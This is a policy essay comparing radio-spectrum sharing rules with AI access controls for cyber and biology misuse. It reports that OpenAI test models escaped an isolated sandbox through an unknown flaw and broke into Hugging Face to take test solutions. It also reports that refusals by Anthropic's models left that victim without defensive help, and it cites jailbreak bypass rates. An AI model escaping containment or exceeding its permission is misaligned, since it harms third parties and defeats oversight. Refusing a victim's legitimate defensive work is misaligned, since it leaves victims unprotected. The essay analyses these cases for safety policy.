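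Reviewing whole accounts ought to help, because several alarms are stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is malicious and the alarms are independent. After one alarm, the chance the account is malicious is still under 1%. After two it is 47%, and after three almost 99%. In practice the alarms are not independent. A penetration tester does similar work every day, so whatever set off the first false alarm will probably set off the next. Three alarms may only mean that the user works in security, so the company needs to know who the user is to interpret them.

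### Fewer blocks for vetted users

Alarms are less reliable in the vetted group because there are fewer offenders to catch. This is the best reason to block fewer of the group's requests. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a company that blocked every flagged request from the general public would refuse about 105 honest requests for each malicious one it stopped. In the vetted group, it would refuse about 1,050. Blocking would be worthwhile only if stopping one malicious request justified that many refusals.

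A detector could block even more honest requests from vetted users, because their work looks more like misuse. If it flagged 26% of their requests, as Anthropic's early classifiers did with expert chemistry questions, it would block about 27,000 honest requests for each malicious one.

Anthropic followed this reasoning with Claude Mythos Preview. It used classifiers to detect three kinds of activity. These ranged from work with almost no honest purpose, such as writing computer worms, to common tasks such as finding flaws. According to Section 3 of an online summary of the model's system card, an alarm did not block the exchange, because only trusted defenders had access. Anthropic could still use the alarms to monitor what those defenders did.

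Verification can greatly increase the share of security requests that a model completes. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, under standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For authorized attack tests, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests in the test OpenAI published in August. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of security work.

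This argument has limits. If vetted users are a tenth as likely to be malicious but use a model that could do ten times as much damage, the expected harm per request is the same as for the public. This may be why OpenAI still monitors everyone in its trusted programs and blocks their highest-risk requests.

The vetted group's base rate of malicious requests can also rise suddenly. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats to Astra. If a thief used one stolen account to send 1,000 of the group's million requests, 1 request in 1,000 would be malicious, ten times the rate assumed for the public. Criminals already want access to restricted models, and Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. For vetted users, a sudden change in an account's behavior may be a better warning sign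 than the content of any single request.

### How long a ban takes

In CBRS, a SAS has five minutes to clear a channel after a sensor detects a radar. Stopping a hacking campaign takes much longer. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days, the company investigated and banned accounts as it identified them.

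Those ten days began when Anthropic detected the campaign, not when the group first used Claude. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalog of attacks, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, the campaign began no more than about two weeks before Anthropic noticed it, and the time from first use to the last ban was between ten days and three and a half weeks. Some of the delay may have been useful, because banning one account immediately could have warned the group before Anthropic found the others.

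Cases from 2026 lasted about as long. One attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organizations. Another, a lone French-speaking activist, used stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including European political organizations. Stolen keys make detection harder because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer.

Classifiers can act immediately when the content itself is dangerous. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. A follow-up investigation found an unauthorized platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Premise 3 therefore holds fairly well for a narrow set of forbidden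 content and poorly for campaigns that investigators have to piece together from many requests.

### Refusing when in doubt

When a CBRS sensor can't determine whether a radar is present, the rules require the system to protect the radar anyway. Under the same rule, an AI system would refuse every request that might be malicious. In cybersecurity, it would refuse many defenders, whose work is often the hardest to distinguish from an attack.

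In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the break-in, but they refused. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

When a CBRS sensor wrongly detects Navy radar, the Navy loses nothing. Only the lower tiers lose their channels, usually for a short time. In AI, the user whom the safeguards refuse may be the victim of an attack, whom they are meant to protect. Refusing when in doubt can therefore leave the victim worse off, and may push them toward a model with fewer safeguards.

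The rule makes more sense in biology. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its newest models could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology. This will obstruct some honest researchers, but unlike a hospital under attack, most of them can wait a few days for approval.

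Even so, Anthropic doesn't think classifiers alone can handle dual-use biology. In two cases from its September report, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the work went largely unblocked. The research could have led to medicines or to weapons, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell which a user intends. It now considers trusted access programs the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities.

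A brief pause is a milder way of handling doubt. When OpenAI's system holds back an answer for a second check, an honest user loses only a little time if the answer passes, but longer interruptions are more disruptive. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

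A sensible default would depend on both the user and the request. Requests for the most destructive tools could stay blocked whenever there was doubt, even for vetted users. The system could answer requests from a verified hospital or utility for ordinary defensive work and record the exchange for review. The hurricane and typhoon waivers in CBRS suggest that it would also need people who could quickly override the default in an emergency.

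### Reports from the targets of attacks

The closest counterpart to a CBRS sensor would be at the places that need protection. Suppose a hospital notices an intruder in its network and reports the time of the attack and the affected internet addresses to an AI company. The company could search its recent records for those addresses. If the attacker had used the company's model to plan or run the attack, the hospital's name or addresses might well appear in the requests.

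This would make the base rate much more favorable. Suppose the search finds three accounts that mentioned the hospital, and one belongs to the attacker. About 98% of alarms from the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would now be correct, because it would be choosing among three accounts instead of a million requests. One of the other accounts could belong to the firm testing the hospital's network in January, whose requests would look like an attack. The hospital's authorization for the test would help the company rule that firm out.

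A credible report could justify suspending the suspected account for a few hours while someone reviewed it. The company could also warn other organizations named in the account's requests. It could temporarily loosen the safeguards for the hospital's security team, a measure that might have spared Hugging Face its search for another model.

A report could not safely trigger an automatic shutdown the way a radar does. A SAS has a list of the transmitters to move, but a hospital's report shows only that somebody is attacking, and usually not who they are or whether they are using AI. Suspending everyone who was doing security work at the time would mostly affect defenders. Reports can also be false. A malicious competitor could accuse a testing firm, or the hospital's night staff could mistake an authorized test for a break-in.

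The search would also fail if the records were missing. Some customers are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic found operators using such exemptions to hide what they were doing. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, no company could search the records.

Victims may also not know which company to notify. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week after it happened. The company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and its monitoring of its own agents had gaps that it has since tried to close. Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI sooner only if it had been able to tell that the attacking models belonged to OpenAI.

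At present, the AI company often informs the victims. Anthropic notified organizations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign, and its September report lists internet addresses and domains that attackers used, which other organizations can look for in their own records.

Customers whose API keys have been stolen could also help detect misuse, since their usage records would show work their staff never did. OpenAI already offers business customers automatic alerts when Astra may have acted outside a user's instructions. A similar alert for unusual API activity might have exposed the thief who used a stolen key for three weeks.

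## How harm from misuse differs from radio interference

Using CBRS as a model for AI access assumes that withdrawing permission ends the harm. This is true of interference with a radar, but a hacker banned by an AI company still has the stolen files and any attack tools the model wrote. The comparison depends on this assumption more than on any other, because ranking, registration and detection all lead to the same remedy of withdrawing access.

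### Six properties of harm

| Property | Interference with a radar | Misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when the source stops | Yes | Only if the attack still needs the model |
| Fades with distance | Yes | No |
| Adds up to a known limit | Yes, −144 dBm per 10 MHz for shipborne radar | No |
| Has a single unit | Yes, power at the receiver | No |
| Depends on intent | No | Often |
| Leads back to its source | Usually | Often not |

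Misuse often leaves something behind after it stops, whereas radio interference does not. Interference can still have permanent effects, such as a collision if it hides an aircraft from a ship's radar. Cutting off Claude could not reverse the harm done by the lone activist who attacked European political organizations with stolen API keys in spring 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. According to Anthropic, the activist combined stolen data with earlier leaks in a dark-web search service that let visitors look up members of the targeted movement by name. The activist also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

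A radio signal weakens as it travels, so a base station in Kansas can't disturb a radar off Virginia. A hacker can attack a computer on another continent as easily as one next door, and the damage spreads along connections between systems. One group of criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A pathogen that passes between people could do more harm the further it travels.

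Radio engineers can add up interference because it all arrives as power at a receiver. *The Perfect Way to Manage Spectrum* (Webb, Medeisis and Minervini, 2025) recommends licenses that limit the total power at the edge of a licensed area and let the holder decide how to use the spectrum. The UK regulator Ofcom used such limits in an auction where Qualcomm bought a band for mobile television. Qualcomm later sold the band to Vodafone, which used it for 4G phone service. The neighbors had no reason to care about the new use because the limit on received power stayed the same.

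AI misuse has no unit of measurement like those used for radio interference. The closest equivalent is probably the risk score that *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives to each of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. It helps investigators decide which cases deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Nobody can say that two accounts scoring 50 are as dangerous as one scoring 100, so a limit on the total score across accounts would mean little.

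Purpose also matters much more in AI than in radio. One customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude draft a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. Deleting the right gene weakens the virus, which helps in making vaccines. The same knowledge could help someone preserve the gene or transfer its function to another virus. But a user can also do harm without meaning to. Guru and colleagues give the example of a novice who creates a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding tool.

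An engineer with the right antenna can usually find a rogue transmitter, but an AI-assisted attack may leave few clues about which model carried it out. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team studied more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company still did not know whether the agents were using a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

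### Why a budget works for interference but not for catastrophes

A SAS keeps interference with a radar below its limit by adding up the predicted signals and removing the strongest stations first. A similar rule for AI would set a limit on total risk and remove the users who contribute most. This doesn't work for the worst harms, where one success is enough. Suppose each of n users has a small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

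1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n users independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. With 100,000 users and a p of one in a million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%.

| Case | Users | Chance per user | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps access | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| The 1,000 heaviest users lose access | 99,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.4% |
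| Nine users in ten lose access | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% |
| Better safeguards make each user less dangerous | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.0% |
| A new jailbreak makes each user more dangerous | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |

In the earlier example of four stations near a radar, removing one station cut the interference by 43%. Here, removing the 1,000 heaviest users barely changes the result, because the calculation assumes they are no more dangerous than anyone else. If they were security firms repairing widely used software, removing them could increase the danger from the remaining users.

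There is some evidence that the most active users are not the most dangerous. Among the banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.27 between the number of attack techniques an account used and its risk score. The riskiest attackers were "not always the loudest or the most prolific". But the study compared attackers only with one another, so it can't show whether heavy users in general are more dangerous than light ones.

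Small probabilities nearly add up. Multiplying 100,000 users by one in a million gives 10%, close to the exact answer, so in principle a regulator could limit the total probability and give each user a share. But nobody can measure one person's chance of causing a catastrophe the way a SAS can calculate a station's signal. The limit would also offer less protection than a limit on interference does. The radar should work as intended when interference stays below −144 dBm, but a total probability of 1% still leaves a 1% chance of the whole catastrophe every year. The users aren't really independent either, because anyone who discovers a jailbreak can publish it.

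A budget makes more sense for frequent, smaller harms such as card fraud. The losses can be summed in dollars, and a few criminals may cause a large share of them. If so, banning those criminals could reduce total losses, much as moving the strongest transmitters reduces total interference.

### Attacks that need the model at every step

*Continuing assistance* is help that an attacker needs throughout an attack. If an AI agent is breaking into a network and chooses each command after reading the result of the last, cutting off the model interrupts the attack, much as a base station stops transmitting when it misses a heartbeat. *One-time assistance*, such as advice the user has read or an exploit the user has saved, remains useful after access ends.

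Some malicious software works rather like a CBRS device. It requests code from a hosted model as it runs, instead of carrying all its attack code. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* covers such programs, including LameHug, which the hacking group APT28 used. Many have API keys written into them, so they can stop working if the provider revokes the keys, as Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains. The provider can also use a key to identify which account to investigate, although the account's owner may be another victim.

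Most of the attackers Guru and colleagues studied wanted tools they could keep. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. But those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Moving between machines was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker of any technique. Between the first and second halves of the one-year study, the use of AI to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and its use to look up accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

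Later cases fit this trend. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" while the models attack websites by themselves. In one of Anthropic's cases, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Cutting off the model after ten hours might have spared many of those organizations. But another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and bans have usually taken days or weeks.

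Many attacks involve both kinds of assistance. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. If the group lost access to the model, the latest version would keep working until a security company learned to detect it. The group would then need another model, or a programmer, to produce a new version.

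A saved exploit remains useful as long as the flaw it targets exists. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, ran Claude in a loop that searched network equipment for flaws and tested exploits on laboratory copies of the equipment. In one month, the loop found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws, and the group kept the successful exploits in a private collection. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group presumably still has the collection.

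Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first *zero-day* exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, and criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with their plan. Google told the maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

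Attackers can also replace a model if they lose access to it. A group called CyberCartel ran its agents on models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI and attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. A ban by one of these companies would probably have slowed the group rather than stopped it. Even an AI access coordinator couldn't stop attackers who turned to developers outside the system. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack that used an agent based on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

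Premise 4 is therefore partly true for hacking. A fast ban can interrupt the autonomous attacks that carry the most risk, at least until the attacker finds another model. But it does little about tools the attacker has already saved and nothing about data already stolen.

### Biological designs and laboratory work

In biology, the useful product is often a document. The orthopoxvirus grant application took about an hour, and Claude Opus 5 drafted its main hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistical plan. Because the work focused on weakening the virus, Anthropic's classifiers did not block it. Banning the applicant after they had saved the file would have made little difference to the plan.

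Laboratory work takes much longer, so researchers might still need a model's help along the way. Anthropic found some evidence of this. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another case, Anthropic banned a platform that served researchers studying chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The platform's operator regained access, and Claude then helped edit the results of their research.

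But these researchers seem to have depended on the model less than many hackers do. The bird flu researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers blocked this work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical. All five of the company's biology cases involve working scientists, who could probably have continued more slowly without Claude. The chikungunya platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A novice whose experiments kept failing might need much more help, and a ban might matter more in that case, but the five cases provide no evidence on that.

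Unlike a hacked server, which a company can disconnect, a pathogen that has begun to spread cannot be recalled. Premise 4 therefore mostly fails for biology, and it is more important to stop dangerous help before the model gives it. Harm can still be prevented after access to the model is withdrawn, because someone has to turn a saved design into a physical sample, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply the material.

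### An intrusion without a malicious user

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an OpenAI test and did not involve a person misusing a model. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. To find the limits of the models' abilities, OpenAI switched off the usual classifiers and used models that refused fewer requests. The models ran in an isolated environment where they could install software packages only through an intermediary server. They used a substantial amount of computing to find a way out (OpenAI, 2026). They found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software, exploited it, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.

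The models then inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to the test. Hugging Face reports that the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. The agents collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, and took test solutions from a production database. They also used accounts at four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

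The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) concludes that no human directed the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to TechCentral.ie. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model. It blames *misalignment*, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developer did not intend.

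Vetting users would not have prevented this, because OpenAI would have passed any check of its identity and purpose. It was entitled to test its own models and had no wish to attack anyone, but the models exceeded their permission. CBRS has no equivalent problem. A base station may malfunction, or its owner may register it incorrectly, but it doesn't search for a way around the SAS to get a better signal.

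Trusted access may even make such incidents more likely, because it gives approved users models with looser safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that these models carry extra risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio similarly argues that customers need to enforce limits on AI agents in their own infrastructure, "not in the model". This advice is sensible, but the models escaped from OpenAI's test environment even though it was also isolated.

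Cutting off access works better here than against many human attackers, though the hard part is noticing the problem in time. The models needed OpenAI's computers for every step, so switching the models off would interrupt the intrusion, and there was no human attacker to continue with a rival's model. OpenAI later deactivated the research model and encrypted it.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This resembles the president's power to order CBRS users off the air in an emergency. But the bill's duty to report serious incidents covers only those outside structured testing, so it might exempt incidents that began in a test, as the Hugging Face hack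 did.

### What the proposed repairs restore

A *rate limit* caps how much a user can ask of a model in a given period. Like a CBRS power limit, it restricts each user's contribution to the total, so it helps most against harms that require heavy use. A strict limit on computing might have ended the Hugging Face attack before the models escaped. It could also have restricted the reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application, whose customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the application itself, which took one customer an hour. Attackers can also get around a limit by dividing their requests among several stolen keys, and a strict limit could hinder honest defenders, who need a lot of computing to search large programs for flaws.

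Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to prepare and, in terms of the formula, keeps the number of users small for a while. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a framework in August for testing advanced models before public release. The tests could help identify which models need a delay, but a delay helps only if somebody uses the time. The repair backlog from Project Glasswing suggests that a few months may not be enough. In biology, a delay might allow DNA manufacturers to improve their screening. A delay would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that was mainly responsible.

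Developers could also wait until defenders have patched the flaws a new model can find. Unlike a ban, a patch makes a saved exploit useless on every updated computer. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and Google fixed it. The same model also found over 400 flaws in the core of one operating system, so patching everything first could take a very long time. Patches can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that opportunistic criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone has updated.

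Many attacks don't rely on a software flaw. Anthropic's cases included phishing and stolen credentials. A patch can't disable a stolen password, so the victim has to revoke it, as Hugging Face did with the credentials the agents had taken. Revoking a credential is perhaps closer to a SAS ending a grant than banning an account is, since it removes the intruder's permission to enter the victim's systems, whichever model the intruder uses.

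Liability makes those responsible for harm pay for it afterwards. A court can express different kinds of damage in money, which provides the common unit that misuse lacks. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that user vetting would miss. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack.

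Liability works only if the victim can find out who was responsible, and Hugging Face could not do that until OpenAI came forward. A hacker with stolen keys is harder to find and may have no money. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the worst harms, because even a large AI company could not pay for the damage from a severe pandemic.

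## AI models outside any access system

A hacker whom OpenAI and Anthropic both turn away can download a capable model and run it on a rented server, where neither company will see the requests. Premise 5, that few can operate outside the system, is close to true in the CBRS band but already false for hacking with AI. However, the models that anyone can download are usually some months behind the restricted ones.

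### Why few people transmit illegally

The certification rule covers sellers as well as users. Part 96 in the eCFR requires every transmitter marketed for the band to be of a certified type, and certified base stations are designed to operate under a SAS's control. Someone who wanted to ignore the SAS would have to build a radio or defeat the security of a certified one.

A rogue station also reveals its position whenever it transmits. A SAS can direct legal stations nearby to report the signal strength and errors they detect, which may help inspectors find the rogue station. SAS operators must carry out the FCC's enforcement instructions. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can fine illegal operators, and the government can seize their equipment.

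Perhaps people follow the CBRS rules mainly because they would gain so little by breaking them. Anyone with a certified device can join the general tier for a fee, which the FCC can reduce if it is unreasonable. A criminal who wants a model to write exploits has no comparable legal option, so they have more reason to look outside the access system.

### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of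 the closed model whose results were most similar.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within NIST, made a similar comparison when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) also tested the model's general abilities. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap with indexes that combine many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to place the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also publishes an average for general ability.

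| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag behind closed models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short security tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity overall | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity overall | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
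| Best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity seems to have narrowed. But when the leading models improve quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in skill. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. CAISI (2026) reports that the best US models, with their external safeguards off, gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, though that network has no defenders.

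Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Even a model that refused far more reliably would offer little protection, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

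The most concrete demonstration is in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the update reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release and the changes published since. The model picked out the security fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired, and combined those flaws into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a certain web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each of six releases. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, without success.

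Evidence on biology is thinner. The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the model refused none of SaferAI's risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models. Neither result shows how much GLM-5.2's answers would help someone in a laboratory.

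### Distillation and stolen weights

A developer can also copy some of a restricted model's abilities without obtaining the model. In *distillation*, the developer sends a stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model on them.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted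 and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind, TechRadar reports.

Distillation may not transfer the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, whose classifiers block advanced attack requests. Blocked answers could not end up in the training data. If this explanation is right, safeguards slow the spread of a capability as well as its direct misuse, and an approved account with looser safeguards would be valuable to a company that wanted to copy the blocked skills.

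GLM-5.3 does not fit this explanation well. Z.ai is also on the agencies' list, yet its model was writing complete exploits only weeks after Kimi K3 appeared. Z.ai may have developed this ability itself or found a way to copy it. Either way, blocking dangerous answers did not keep this ability out of open-weight models for long.

Stealing the weights would be worse than distillation, since the thief would have the full model with no lag. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, which shows that an insider could plausibly steal weights.

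### Borrowed accounts and foreign providers

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview only a few days after it became available to selected partners. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a small group that included a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online address using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It reportedly used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks.

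Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, a spokesperson said the breach was confined to the vendor's systems and had not affected Anthropic's own. The details of how the group got in and what it did come from press reports.

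This kind of leak is the easiest to repair, because Anthropic can close an account or an address. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Foreign providers could check their users and block dangerous requests, but US rules may not apply to them and a shared ban would not bind them. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development when AISI and CAISI tested it, before Moonshot had released the weights. According to TechInformed, its license requires some companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Purely internal use is exempt, so Moonshot cannot use the license to screen a hacker who runs a private copy.

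CBRS hardly has this problem, because signals fade with distance. Foreign transmitters matter mainly near the borders, where the SAS applies agreements with Canada and Mexico.

### Whether bought time is enough

If the capability spreads anyway, restricting a model only delays its misuse. Defenders reply that they need that delay to repair their software. AISI likewise describes the lag as a short period in which to prepare.

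On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release those models without adequate safeguards. Two days later, Andrew Strait of AISI suggested that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). GLM-5.3 came out in August, less than three months after Anthropic's forecast and four to five months after Mythos Preview. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived".

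Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is less clear. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from August, puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos appeared. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's weak safeguards. But an attacker only needs a model that can break into the target, and the Firefox experiment suggests that GLM-5.3 is good enough to break into some important targets. The first such model arrived sooner than Anthropic forecast, but one company's release doesn't amount to the "many" in that forecast, so the rest of it is still open.

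Some observers had doubts about the head start from the beginning. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers two studies in which small open models reproduced most of Anthropic's published flaw analyses. Reproducing these analyses is easier than finding the flaws in a large program or writing exploits for them. Skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

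The defenders' reply is strongest if trusted users keep their head start. They moved on to newer models while GLM-5.3 was catching up with old ones, so they may stay several months ahead. Within those months, they have to find each flaw, repair it and install the repair. Project Glasswing found flaws quickly enough, but repairs to open-source projects fell far behind. For that software, the head start is already shorter than the time repairs take. In biology, there is no comparable record of how anyone used a head start.

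The Firefox attack also suggests that a shorter gap between publishing a fix and delivering it would help, even if no AI company restricted access to its models.

Events in October made the harm from losing the head start easier to see, but not easier to measure. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack in which a suspected China-linked group used AI to help build its exploits. AI assistance alone doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that people had begun to call the month "Black October" after a rush of serious flaws became public.

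Lambert, an AI researcher, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. As of October 30 he still largely held this view, though he was nervous about it. He points out that a Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, because the attacker also has to get people to visit the page. The rise in disclosed flaws is hard to interpret, since it could also come from defenders finding and reporting more of them.

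### When restrictions burden only honest users

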